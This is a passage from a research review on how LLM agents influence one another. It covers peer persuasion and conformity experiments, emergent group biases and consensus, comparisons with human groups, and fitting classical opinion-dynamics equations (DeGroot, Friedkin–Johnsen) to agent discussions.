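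In the last comparison, three misleading peers appealed to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles lowered the 7B representative's accuracy further, and on some questions it rose slightly. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B representative's accuracy across the academic subjects. All three styles lowered it by up to seven points when a passage left the answer open, but none did when the passage contained the answer. Ko and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be more sensitive to persuasion, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence that this holds generally.

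Reasoning protected agents less here than it did against bare answer letters. Ko and colleagues also used a reasoning model as the representative and found it similarly susceptible. Perhaps a plausible argument gives a reasoning model more to build on than a bare letter does, though this wasn't tested in either study.

### Flawed arguments

If agents respond to arguments, it matters whether they respond to good ones. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after every part is replaced. The agents ran on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B and held opinions on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion. The listener then accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and changed its own opinion by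 at most one point.

An automatic classifier labelled about 20% of the arguments as fallacious. Many of these rested on irrelevant premises or appealed to authority. Cau and colleagues report that when opinions started out evenly spread, about 68% of Llama listeners and 54% of Mistral listeners changed their opinion after a fallacious argument. They conclude that fallacies help change opinions.

These figures can't support that conclusion on their own, because the manuscript gives no comparable acceptance rate for sound arguments. Mistral listeners accepted arguments of all kinds more than 60% of the time when the speaker agreed with the statement more than they did, and as little as 20% of the time when the speaker agreed less. The 54% acceptance rate after fallacies falls within that range, so the fallacies may have made no difference. The classifier is another weak point, since one of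 its most common categories is a catch-all for faults that fit no other label.

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) compared flawed arguments with sound ones. A helper model rewrote the persuader's messages, adding fallacies in one condition and making the arguments valid and fair in the other. According to Cau and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the flawed arguments significantly more often than with the sound ones. However, the model is now old, and the instruction to be fair may have made the sound arguments milder.

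The ship experiment gives better evidence about wording. Groups of Mistral agents came to agree with the statement they discussed, whether it claimed that the ship was the same or that it was different. Llama groups moved towards agreeing with the first statement and mildly disagreeing with the second, which is at least consistent. An early version of the paper, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, suggested that the agents might be sycophantic, or too eager to agree with whoever was speaking. The published version dropped this explanation because the agents favoured speakers who agreed with the *statement* and often rejected those who didn't.

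### Separating the speaker from the listener

When one agent persuades another, the speaker may be persuasive or the listener may be easy to persuade. Testing one pair of models isn't enough to tell which, but researchers can separate the two explanations by having every model try to persuade every other and recording the results in a table.

The invented example below has three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar. Each number is the average shift in the listener's opinion towards the speaker's, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

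| Speaker | Ash listens | Birch listens | Cedar listens | Speaker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Birch | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cedar | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Listener's average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the full table, the listener matters more than the speaker. The listeners' averages range from 0.2 to 0.8, while the speakers' averages range only from 0.4 to 0.6. Ash yields to everyone, and Cedar yields to hardly anyone. A researcher who had results only for Ash and Cedar talking to each other would see that Cedar shifts Ash by 0.9 and Ash shifts Cedar by 0.1, and might conclude that Cedar is a very persuasive speaker.

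The averages also give a prediction of how much each speaker will shift each listener. Ash's average as a speaker is 0.1 below the overall average of 0.5, and Birch's average as a listener is exactly 0.5, so Ash should shift Birch by 0.4. The actual shift is 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is specific to this pair, and could arise if, for example, Birch found Ash's arguments especially weak.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) built tables like this for real models. They tested seven open-weight models on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, judging whether a text was sarcastic, and answering yes-or-no commonsense questions. Two models first answered separately and explained their answers. When they disagreed, the listener received both models' answers and explanations and answered again. The researchers ran each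 step ten times to measure how far the probability of each answer moved.

The shifts were large, with most scores above 0.5. In the tables that pair the largest model from each of the four families, the listeners' averages had a standard deviation of 0.19 across models and tasks, compared with 0.10 for the speakers' averages, which is about 3.6 times the variance. Gemma 27B was the most susceptible listener on every task (0.78 to 0.89) and also one of the better speakers, so a persuasive model can still be easily swayed. On the sarcasm task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was both the least susceptible listener (0.28) and by far the most persuasive speaker.

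Influence also depended on which models were paired. On sarcasm, Qwen 72B shifted Llama 70B by 0.53, but Llama shifted Qwen by only 0.13. Qwen often became more attached to its first answer after reading Llama's objection, an effect Laustsen and colleagues call backfiring.

The quality of the explanations accounts for some of this. In one test, the researchers swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model saw the other's work as its own and its own work as the other's. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's explanations, whether these were presented as their own or as the other agent's. The content of an explanation mattered more than its apparent source, at least for this pair on this task. The test identified the sources only as "you" and "the other agent", so the result doesn't conflict with the effects of group labels.

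### Certainty and size

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that were more certain when tested alone tended to yield more easily. They counted a model as certain about a text if it gave the same answer all ten times. Across the models and tasks, the rank correlation between certainty and susceptibility was 0.61. This rests on only 12 points from four models, but it does not support using certainty as a sign of firmness.

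Gemma 27B's results suggest a reason. In the sarcasm task, it gave the same answer all ten times for about 98% of the texts. It chose the same label for 92% of the texts, although each of the two labels was correct for roughly half of them. Its consistency came mostly from a strong tendency to choose one label, and a peer who offers a reason may easily change an answer based on such a tendency. Yielding may even have been sensible, since hearing from a peer improved accuracy most on this task. It generally reduced accuracy on the easier task of judging whether a text was positive or negative.

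Size predicts persuasiveness little better in this study. Within each family, the larger model looked more persuasive overall, but mostly because of tests in which a model faced a copy of itself. When different models were paired, small Gemma and Llama models swayed larger models in their family at least as much as the larger models swayed them. Small Qwen models did not, which fits the results from Ko and colleagues, whose Qwen representatives were also less affected by smaller Qwen peers.

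Other studies find that larger models resist better. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models more often kept a correct answer when a user offered a wrong opinion. Soffer and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. Among their 12 models, size very strongly predicted how many questions a model could solve alone, but its effect on conformity was not statistically significant when the model answered immediately. Models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. A larger model may therefore resist mainly because it can more often get the answer right on its own, an advantage that would shrink on a task such as detecting sarcasm in a short text.

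Susceptibility also depends on the prompt. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the listener's own earlier answer and explanation from it, Llama's influence on Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama 70B stayed at 0.53. This change would make Qwen look like one of the weakest models instead of one of the firmest, so a ranking of models by susceptibility holds only for a particular way of presenting the discussion.

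### After the first exchange

In most of these tests, the listener reads the other side once and gives a final answer. As with the scripted majorities, it can't argue back. A label also keeps its full influence, because the listener has no chance to learn whether the outsider is usually right.

A single exchange may still capture much of the change in opinion. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents discussed a topic for several rounds, and their opinions usually moved most in the first round and little afterwards. But each topic had a point towards which both agents tended to drift, wherever they started. So when an agent shifts towards the speaker, part of that shift may be drift towards this point. The tables by Laustsen and colleagues average over shifts in both directions where possible, which should reduce this problem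 but may not remove it.

Longer conversations can also end in ways that a first reply wouldn't reveal. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) followed pairs of agents for 20 rounds. Two agents running on the model Luna moved closer together, while a Luna agent and a Gemini agent moved further apart, whichever of them was assigned to persuade. Most agents had stopped changing their ratings by the last three rounds, but they hadn't necessarily reached agreement.

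## Free discussions among agents without a planted persuader

In a live discussion, unlike in a scripted test, every agent both influences and responds to the others, so a small leaning toward one opinion can grow until the whole group holds it.

Suppose five agents discuss whether a town should spend a grant on a library or a swimming pool. When asked alone, each picks the library 60% of the time. In each round, a program selects one agent at random, shows it the other four agents' choices and asks it to choose again. The agent picks the library 60% of the time if the others are evenly split, 90% if three of them favour the library and 30% if only one does. If all four agree, it joins them.

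In a hypothetical group of five agents, Sol, Ira and Noor initially favor the library, while Kit and Wren favor the pool. If Kit goes first, three of the other four agents favor the library, and Kit has a 90% chance of switching to it. If Kit switches and Wren goes next, Wren joins the other four, making the group unanimous after two rounds. But if Noor goes first, the other four are evenly split, and Noor has a 40% chance of switching to the pool. If Noor switches, only Sol still agrees with Ira, who then has a 70% chance of switching too. If Ira does, Sol follows. The same starting opinions can therefore lead to unanimous support for either option, depending on chance and the order of turns.

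If all five agents make their first choices alone, each with a 60% chance of choosing the library over the pool, and the rounds then continue until they agree, the group settles on the library 76% of the time. Someone who saw only the final answers couldn't tell whether the agents had persuaded each other, copied each other or shared a leaning from the start.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

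Agents can reach agreement just by copying one another. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, describes an experiment in which large groups of agents agreed on an arbitrary choice. Öz (2026) reported on the experiment in August 2026 in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

The agents chose between two options called "k" and "z", and half of them started on each. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the others' random names and current choices, and asked it which option to support. The agents exchanged no arguments, remembered nothing from earlier turns and gained nothing by agreeing. Models often prefer one label to another (they strongly preferred "Yes" to "No", for example). To keep such a preference from consistently helping one side, the researchers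 used letters and kept swapping them at random.

In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did in the time allowed, about ten turns per agent. The difference came from how strongly each model followed the majority, and for most models this tendency weakened as the group grew. Above a certain group size, agreement becomes so slow that it practically never happens. The estimated limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

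The evidence at 1,000 agents is limited. The time GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers inferred from how strongly agents followed a majority that a group of that size would agree.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and suggests that the limits arise because agents have trouble reading long lists of opinions. Agents followed a three-to-one majority perfectly at every group size, but they became worse at detecting a slim majority as the list grew. This may not be the whole explanation, because De Marzo and colleagues had found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks with longer lists.

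Many groups in this experiment became unanimous without arguments or any lasting preference for one side. This doesn't mean copying explains agreement on questions that matter. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

### Preferences that appear only in a group

When agents do have a preference, the group may not follow it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026), using the *naming game*, a standard model of how conventions form.

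In each turn, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population. Groups usually settle on one word, as expected when the rules reward matching, but the rules don't favor either word.

Running thousands of language-model agents would be slow and expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated them using recorded probabilities. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so they could record how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

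In groups of 24 agents running on Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o, interaction changed the starting preferences in three ways:

- **Amplification:** agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" at the start, and groups settled on "Mexican" even more often than that preference implied.
- **Creation:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal:** agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay".

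The Llama reversal occurred only in groups of six or more. Larger groups were also more predictable. As the GPT-4o populations grew, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one, so the same word wins every time. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". In a few cases, such as large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", the agents often failed to agree.

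A reversal can be explained by how individual agents respond to their history. Flint and colleagues measured an agent's starting preference when its memory was empty. After a few encounters, the model has a different context and may have a different preference. For example, it could choose "straight" on its first turn but be quicker to move to "gay" after a mismatch. Most turns in a long game happen after such encounters, so the second tendency can decide the result. The simulations consist only of these individual responses, so researchers could predict the group's bias by testing one agent with many different histories, but would miss it if they tested the agent only once, with no history.

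### Discussions in words

Agents in the experiments above exchange single letters or words. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) is an early study of agents that exchange arguments. It gave five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents different nationalities and asked them survey questions about international relations, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. Each agent answered privately before and after a discussion.

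The group's final answer tended to follow the first speaker's, but less so when the agents started with more varied opinions. First speakers often changed their own answer before anyone else had spoken. Baltaji and colleagues attribute these early changes to the prompt, which named the other participants' nationalities and so gave a clue to what they might think.

In debates that began with four agents against one, 46% of the lone dissenters had changed their private answer by the end, compared with 14.5% of agents in groups that began unanimous. The difference of about 31 percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect of being outnumbered. It may be too high, because agents' answers may be less stable on questions that divide them. About 60% of the changes in the unanimous groups matched the group's final answer, so these changes weren't all due to chance, and some groups had moved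 together away from an opinion that every member had started with.

The other 54% of lone dissenters returned to their first answer in private. According to Baltaji and colleagues, about half of these agents had expressed a different opinion during the discussion, which would mean they gave way only in public. This estimate is doubtful because the relevant column of their table gives 73%, and it gives 84% for agents in unanimous groups, who had no opponents to give way to.

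*Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models in a simulated online forum. Agents with assigned personalities and opinions posted in turn for five rounds, and the researchers repeated each discussion 25 times. They measured how often agents moved towards the majority, as a share of all their chances to change opinion. Most of the general-purpose models scored between 10% and 20%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 19.45%, and the reasoning model o1-mini scored only 3.13%.

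These figures are lower than the conformity rates in scripted tests, partly because they include agents that already agreed with the majority and had no reason to change position. The paper's abstract says smaller models conform more, but GPT-4o is not a small model, and the paper concludes that size has no simple effect.

The finding that reasoning models conform less is better supported, but it may have little to do with resisting pressure. The prompt gave each agent an opinion to defend, and a model that follows instructions more closely will keep defending it whatever the others write. Lin and colleagues also didn't test agents alone, so some of the measured conformity may be changes of opinion that would have happened without a discussion.

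### How people compare

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (*DEBATE*, 2026) recorded 2,832 people in the United States discussing contested statements in groups of four, to find out whether people converge as much as agents do. Each person first rated their agreement with a statement privately on a six-point scale. They then chatted briefly online with each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post before each chat. At the end, they privately rated the statement again.

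The researchers then created an agent to imitate each participant. They gave each agent its participant's demographic details, first rating, the reasons for that rating and first post, and had the agents hold the same series of conversations.

In the human groups, the spread of opinions hardly changed, either in the posts or in the private ratings. In the agent groups, it shrank substantially in both. The agents did worst when left to themselves. On one set of statements, the average gap between the opinions expressed by a GPT-5 mini agent and by the person it imitated was 1.04 points when the agent responded to real human messages. It grew to 1.28 when all the messages came from agents. (The scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5.)

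The comparison shows that the agents are poor stand-ins for people, but it doesn't show that they persuaded each other. It covers seven statements with a known scientific answer, such as the claim that the planets' positions at a person's birth can influence their personality. An agent imitating a believer in astrology may gradually drop that role, whoever it talks to. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which networks of agents tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view. DEBATE doesn't include a condition where agents post without partners, which would show how much their opinions drift without discussion.

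Chuang and colleagues also tried to make the agents more humanlike by training Llama 3.1 8B on some of the recorded conversations. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the next human message, and direct preference optimization trained it to prefer the human message to one it had written itself. On statements not in the training data, the average gap in full conversations fell from 1.68 to 1.47 with fine-tuning and to 1.36 with preference optimization. The agents also converged much less, even though the training covered only single messages.

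The improvement wasn't consistent. For new groups discussing statements from the training data, fine-tuning left the gap in full conversations at 1.65, while preference optimization reduced it to 1.36. Most people in the recordings kept their opinions, so an agent can resemble them just by repeating its first one, which makes it unclear what the model learned. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained agents still differ from people in how they change their opinions.

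### The same agents without a group

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared group discussion with a solo run, a comparison that these studies lack. They gave 25 agents everyday roles, such as nurse or accountant, and opinions spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for. The agents, running on one of three small open-weight models, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. In the solo run, the same agents began with the same messages, but from round two onwards each saw only its own previous message.

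A separate model read each agent's opinion from its text. The table shows the variance of these opinions, which is 0 if all agents hold the same opinion and 1 if they are evenly split between the two extremes. The average variance in round one was 0.573 in every condition.

| Who reads whom | Variance in round ten | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (solo) | 0.324 | 44% |
| About six neighbours, with a few long-distance links | 0.165 | 70% |
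| Six or seven neighbours, mostly in the same half of the group | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.075 | 86% |

Groups ended with less variety than the matching solo agents in 98 of 108 runs, but much of the loss happened without discussion. When all agents read one another, the average variance fell by 0.498, compared with 0.249 in the solo runs. By this measure, only half of the apparent convergence came from interaction. In the network with the least convergence, interaction accounted for about 40%.

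Part of the solo loss probably came from a change in the prompt rather than from the models' own opinions. Nearly all of the loss occurred between rounds one and two, and only the round-one prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. This change affected solo agents and groups equally, so comparing them is still fair.

Solo agents became more moderate on average, while agents in groups became more extreme. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended up on the same side, and in 21 of those runs all 25 agents held the same extreme opinion. Compromise can't explain this, because averaging the balanced starting opinions would have brought the group close to neutral.

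Two explanations remain. The model may favour one side, in which case the same side should win whenever that model discusses that topic. Or a majority may have formed by chance and then grown, as in the example of the library and the pool, in which case the winner should vary. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times with different random settings, and all three runs ended in the same type of outcome in only 8 of 36 combinations. But the outcome types are based on how one-sided the group became, not on which side won, so we can't use them to choose between the explanations.

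### Persuasion, copying and shared leanings

Other studies measure the model's leaning more directly. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) added a "default" agent with no political identity to debates between a Republican and a Democrat agent. When the default agent favoured one side, the opposing partisan conceded the most. When it favoured neither, the two partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans moved towards the model's leaning even when the default agent took no part, so they weren't simply following that agent. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reported that Republican agents consistently moved towards Democrat positions, while Democrat agents hardly moved.

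This pattern fits a shared leaning, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. A model that leans towards one side may also write better arguments for it, and its agents would then be responding to those arguments. Having different models write the two sides' messages could help separate the effects if the listeners' model stayed the same.

In their later experiments, De Marzo and colleagues varied the starting majority and found that it decided the outcome for some pairs of opinions but not for others. For Gemma 3 27B, the majority's pull was strong enough in more than 60% of the pairs to keep a group stuck on the side that the model itself didn't favour. The same was true in 60% of the pairs for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

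*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) used choices with no right answer and set the model's leaning directly, by raising or lowering the probability that it would pick one option. This method shows how a group responds to a leaning of known size, but not how large a model's leaning is on a real question.

In a pilot by Nasim and Fay, agents with different ages, jobs and writing styles chose their own opening opinions. All of them hedged, and a separate model scored every opinion as exactly neutral. Nasim and Fay therefore had to assign opinions to create disagreement, and Lin and colleagues and Fadel and colleagues also assigned them. When agents with assigned opinions converge, some may only be abandoning a role that the prompt gave them.

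Nasim and Fay then let 30 agents discuss each of eight claims with no campaign trying to influence them. The average opinion moved much further on some claims than on others, but the agents' opinions consistently became more alike. The average alone would not show convergence on a claim where opposing opinions both moved to the middle. These runs are a good baseline for measuring a campaign's effect, but a solo run is needed to separate the effect of interaction from the model's own leaning, because the agents here were still reading each other.

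Even comparing a group with a solo run can't separate persuasion from copying. The agents in Fadel and colleagues' groups read each other's reasoning, which also revealed each other's opinions. To isolate the effect of arguments, researchers could run the same group twice, once with full messages and once with only the opinions, and compare both with the solo run. None of these experiments made that comparison, so it remains unknown how much of the convergence came from persuasion rather than copying.

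### Slowing the loss of disagreement

Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to preserve variety by changing what agents read or how they reply:

- **Private Anchor** has each agent write a private reply before its public one, and tells it to rely mainly on its own view.
- **Role-Grounding Reasoning** has each agent begin with an observation from its own role, such as what a nurse sees at work, and tells it that the number of people who agree is not a reason.
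- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate** removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back arguments from a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changes its opinion only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that stays put for two rounds also has to answer an argument for the other side.

Without any of these changes, the average variance across the three networks was 0.113 in round ten. It was 0.179 for the public replies with Private Anchor, 0.187 with Role-Grounding Reasoning and 0.226 with Order-Balanced Debate. Order-Balanced Debate also reduced the number of runs that ended with everyone on one side from 53 to 5.

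The method succeeds partly because it accepts a change only when two answers agree, which slows all changes, including those that respond to a good argument. It also uses the same model to guide the discussion and to measure the result, so the measured gain may be larger than the real one. Its groups still ended with less variety than the solo agents, whose average variance was 0.324.

All three methods mostly delayed the loss of variance. Groups normally lost half of their variance by about the third round, and with the changes this happened about one round later. More than 60% of the total loss had already occurred by round two, when agents first read each other's messages. Like Soffer and colleagues, Fadel and colleagues therefore recommend collecting each agent's judgment before it reads anyone else's. They would treat later messages as arguments, not as additional votes.

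## Mathematical models of opinion change, tested on agents

Researchers write a rule that calculates each round's opinions from the previous round's, then check it against what agents do. They use it to estimate how much weight each agent gives the others and to predict where the next group will end up. Comparing a group with a solo run shows only how much interaction changes opinions in total. Most researchers start from two rules devised for people long before language models existed.

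### Repeated averaging

In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) lists each agent's opinion in round t as a number, and W is a square table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is the weight agent i gives to agent j's opinion. Agents can also give weight to their own current opinion. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1.

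Suppose Sol's opinion is 1, Ira's and Noor's are both 0, and each agent weights all three opinions equally. After one round, each holds (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/3, and nothing changes after that. With unequal weights, agreement usually takes longer, and the agents that others weight most heavily have more influence on the final value. The group always reaches agreement if every agent's opinion can spread to every other agent, directly or through others, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

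Real groups often don't agree, so in 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a lasting attachment to one's starting opinion:

x(t+1) = ΛW x(t) + (I − Λ) x(0)

The list x(0) holds the starting opinions. Λ is a table with each agent's susceptibility, a number λ from 0 to 1, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal. For a single agent, the rule is:

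new opinion = λ × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − λ) × (own starting opinion)

If all three agents have a susceptibility of 0.8, Sol moves to 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47, while Ira and Noor move to 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The average is still 1/3, so every later round gives the same values and the disagreement is permanent.

Here λ measures only how little an agent holds to its starting opinion, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of susceptibility. An agent with λ = 1 would still never change its opinion if it gave all the weight in its row of W to itself.

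### An agent that never moves

*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) calls an agent at the other extreme, with λ = 0, fully stubborn. Suppose Sol always stays at 1 while Ira and Noor keep averaging all three opinions. If Ira and Noor both hold y, their next opinion is (1 + 2y)/3, which cuts their distance from Sol by a third. Starting from 0, they move to 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70, and they reach 0.98 after ten rounds.

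The same thing happens in any connected DeGroot group with one stubborn agent. Averaging never moves anyone further from the fixed opinion than the most distant agent already is. Because the group is connected, the fixed opinion influences every agent, directly or through others, within a limited number of rounds. Over those rounds, the largest distance shrinks by at least some minimum fraction, so repeating the process brings it toward zero. Giving the stubborn agent less weight only slows this convergence.

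Attachment to starting opinions prevents a complete takeover. If Ira and Noor have a susceptibility of 0.8, they settle at 0.57 instead of 1. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, prove that a single agent can still dominate a Friedkin–Johnsen group if it is stubborn and influential enough. Adding ordinary agents or making them more stubborn protects the group, but stubborn agents also find it harder to agree on anything. (Experimenters test the same idea with planted persuaders.)

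### From messages to numbers

Both models take numbers as input, but agents write text, so each message has to be converted into a score. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an existing sentiment classifier trained on tweets. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model to rate each message from −3 (against) to 3 (for).

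In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They scored each post by subtracting its similarity to a text against a position from its similarity to a text in favour of it. Of the three methods, the sentiment classifier is the most likely to mistake an agent's tone for its position.

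Researchers then find the weights that best predict each round from the one before. Suppose an agent started at 1, the weighted average of current opinions is 0.5, and the agent moves to 0.6. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, 0.6 = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × 1, so λ is 0.8. With many agents and rounds, no single set of weights fits every move exactly, so researchers choose the set with the smallest sum of squared errors, a method called least squares.

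The models become difficult to fit once agents nearly agree. If everyone an agent reads holds almost the same opinion, the data can't show which of them the agent is following.

### Discussions about Noah

In a study by He and colleagues, five agents discussed the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, so the models had no existing opinion of him. Each agent received a different starting stance, from strongly positive to strongly negative. The table shows the fitting errors for groups whose members all ran on the same model.

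| Model | DeGroot error | Friedkin–Johnsen error | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 | 0.98 |

Both models fit DeepSeek V3 best and Mistral Large worst. He and colleagues kept each agent's first message in its prompt only for the Friedkin–Johnsen runs, so the two columns of errors come from different conversations and can't be used to judge which model is better. This is how the DeGroot model can have lower errors even though it is a special case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model (λ = 1) and so couldn't fit the same data better.

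The errors also aren't scaled by how much opinions varied. Almost any rule gives small errors for a group whose tone hardly changes, so part of DeepSeek's advantage could come from steadier conversations.

All the susceptibilities are above 0.8, so starting opinions kept less than a fifth of the weight. The ranking of the models is less informative, because it changes with the measure and the group. Once the weight that agents gave to their own current opinion is removed, roughly 75% of the weight went to other agents in the DeepSeek group and 71% in the Mistral group, although Mistral had the higher susceptibility. In a group that mixed all five models, Mistral had the lowest susceptibility, at 0.86, and the others were at or very near 1. Fitted susceptibility seems to depend more on the particular discussion than on the model.

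### Agreement in the wrong place

Yazici and colleagues put the DeGroot model to a harder test by writing the weights W into the prompts instead of fitting them afterwards, which let them predict the final opinion before the discussion began. "Self-confident" agents had to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80%, "open-minded" agents 60%, and both divided the rest equally among the agents whose opinions they could read. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds.

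The agents' opinions converged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, or 0.165 when the prompts gave no numerical weights. But the typical error in the predicted final opinion was 0.32. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

The groups' final opinions depended much more on the topic than on their starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could end up against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay that way. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it.

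The model did predict how fast the agents converged. Disagreement should halve every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which measures how slowly opinions mix in the network. That is about every three rounds when |λ₂| is 0.8, and about every six and a half when it is 0.9. The measured times closely matched this formula.

If agents are weakly pulled towards one shared opinion, a model that leaves out this pull would get the speed of convergence about right but the final opinion wrong. Suppose agents take 95% of each new opinion from DeGroot averaging and 5% from a fixed view that they all share. The starting opinions still account for 77% of the group's average after five rounds and 36% after 20, but less than 2% after 80. The final opinion therefore depends almost entirely on the shared view, yet when λ₂ is 0.8 the pull shortens the halving time only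 from 3.1 rounds to 2.5.

### Adding the pull to the equation

Probine and colleagues tested for such a pull by adding a term to the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ₀ z(0) + λ_b b

The opinions z run from −1 to 1, b is an opinion that every agent drifts towards, and the three weights add up to 1. The researchers fitted this equation and several simpler ones to groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 and read random samples of their neighbours' posts.

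Adding the pull reduced the error in the group's average opinion by 81–88% for Llama and 56–66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved the fit on two topics and made it slightly worse on climate change. Attachment to starting opinions added almost nothing, with a weight of at most 0.04. Letting agents give more weight to those who already agreed with them didn't help either.

For Llama agents discussing gun control, the fitted weight on neighbours' opinions was only 0.004, compared with 0.29 for the pull towards b (b = 0.85). With these values, a group that started unanimously at −1 would settle at about 0.63. The weight on neighbours' opinions was higher for Gemma agents discussing the same topic, at 0.16, so not all models had a weight near zero. Still, equations with no social influence matched or beat the others for several combinations of model and topic.

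Probine and colleagues don't equate b with a belief inside the model. The value of b could also come from the prompts, which reminded agents of their assigned stance before each post, or from a quirk of the scoring method. They tested each combination on only eight held-out runs.

### Opinions that leave the starting range

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers in it, so under both classical models, opinions stay within the range of the starting opinions. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) looked for violations of this limit. Three agents diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, and each gave probabilities for the five diseases it considered most likely. Each agent then revised its answer five times, each time after reading one other agent's previous answer. There were 30 runs per language model.

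In one Llama 3.1 70B run, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above where any agent had started. The probability exceeded the agents' starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen3 32B runs and 27% of gpt-oss-20b runs. With a cutoff of 0.02 instead of 0.10, it left the range in about three quarters of runs for all three models. Chance alone should produce small excursions, because the agents' answers are partly random, unlike the classical equations.

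Pokharel and Dantu explain the larger excursions with a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that an agent may never have stated:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

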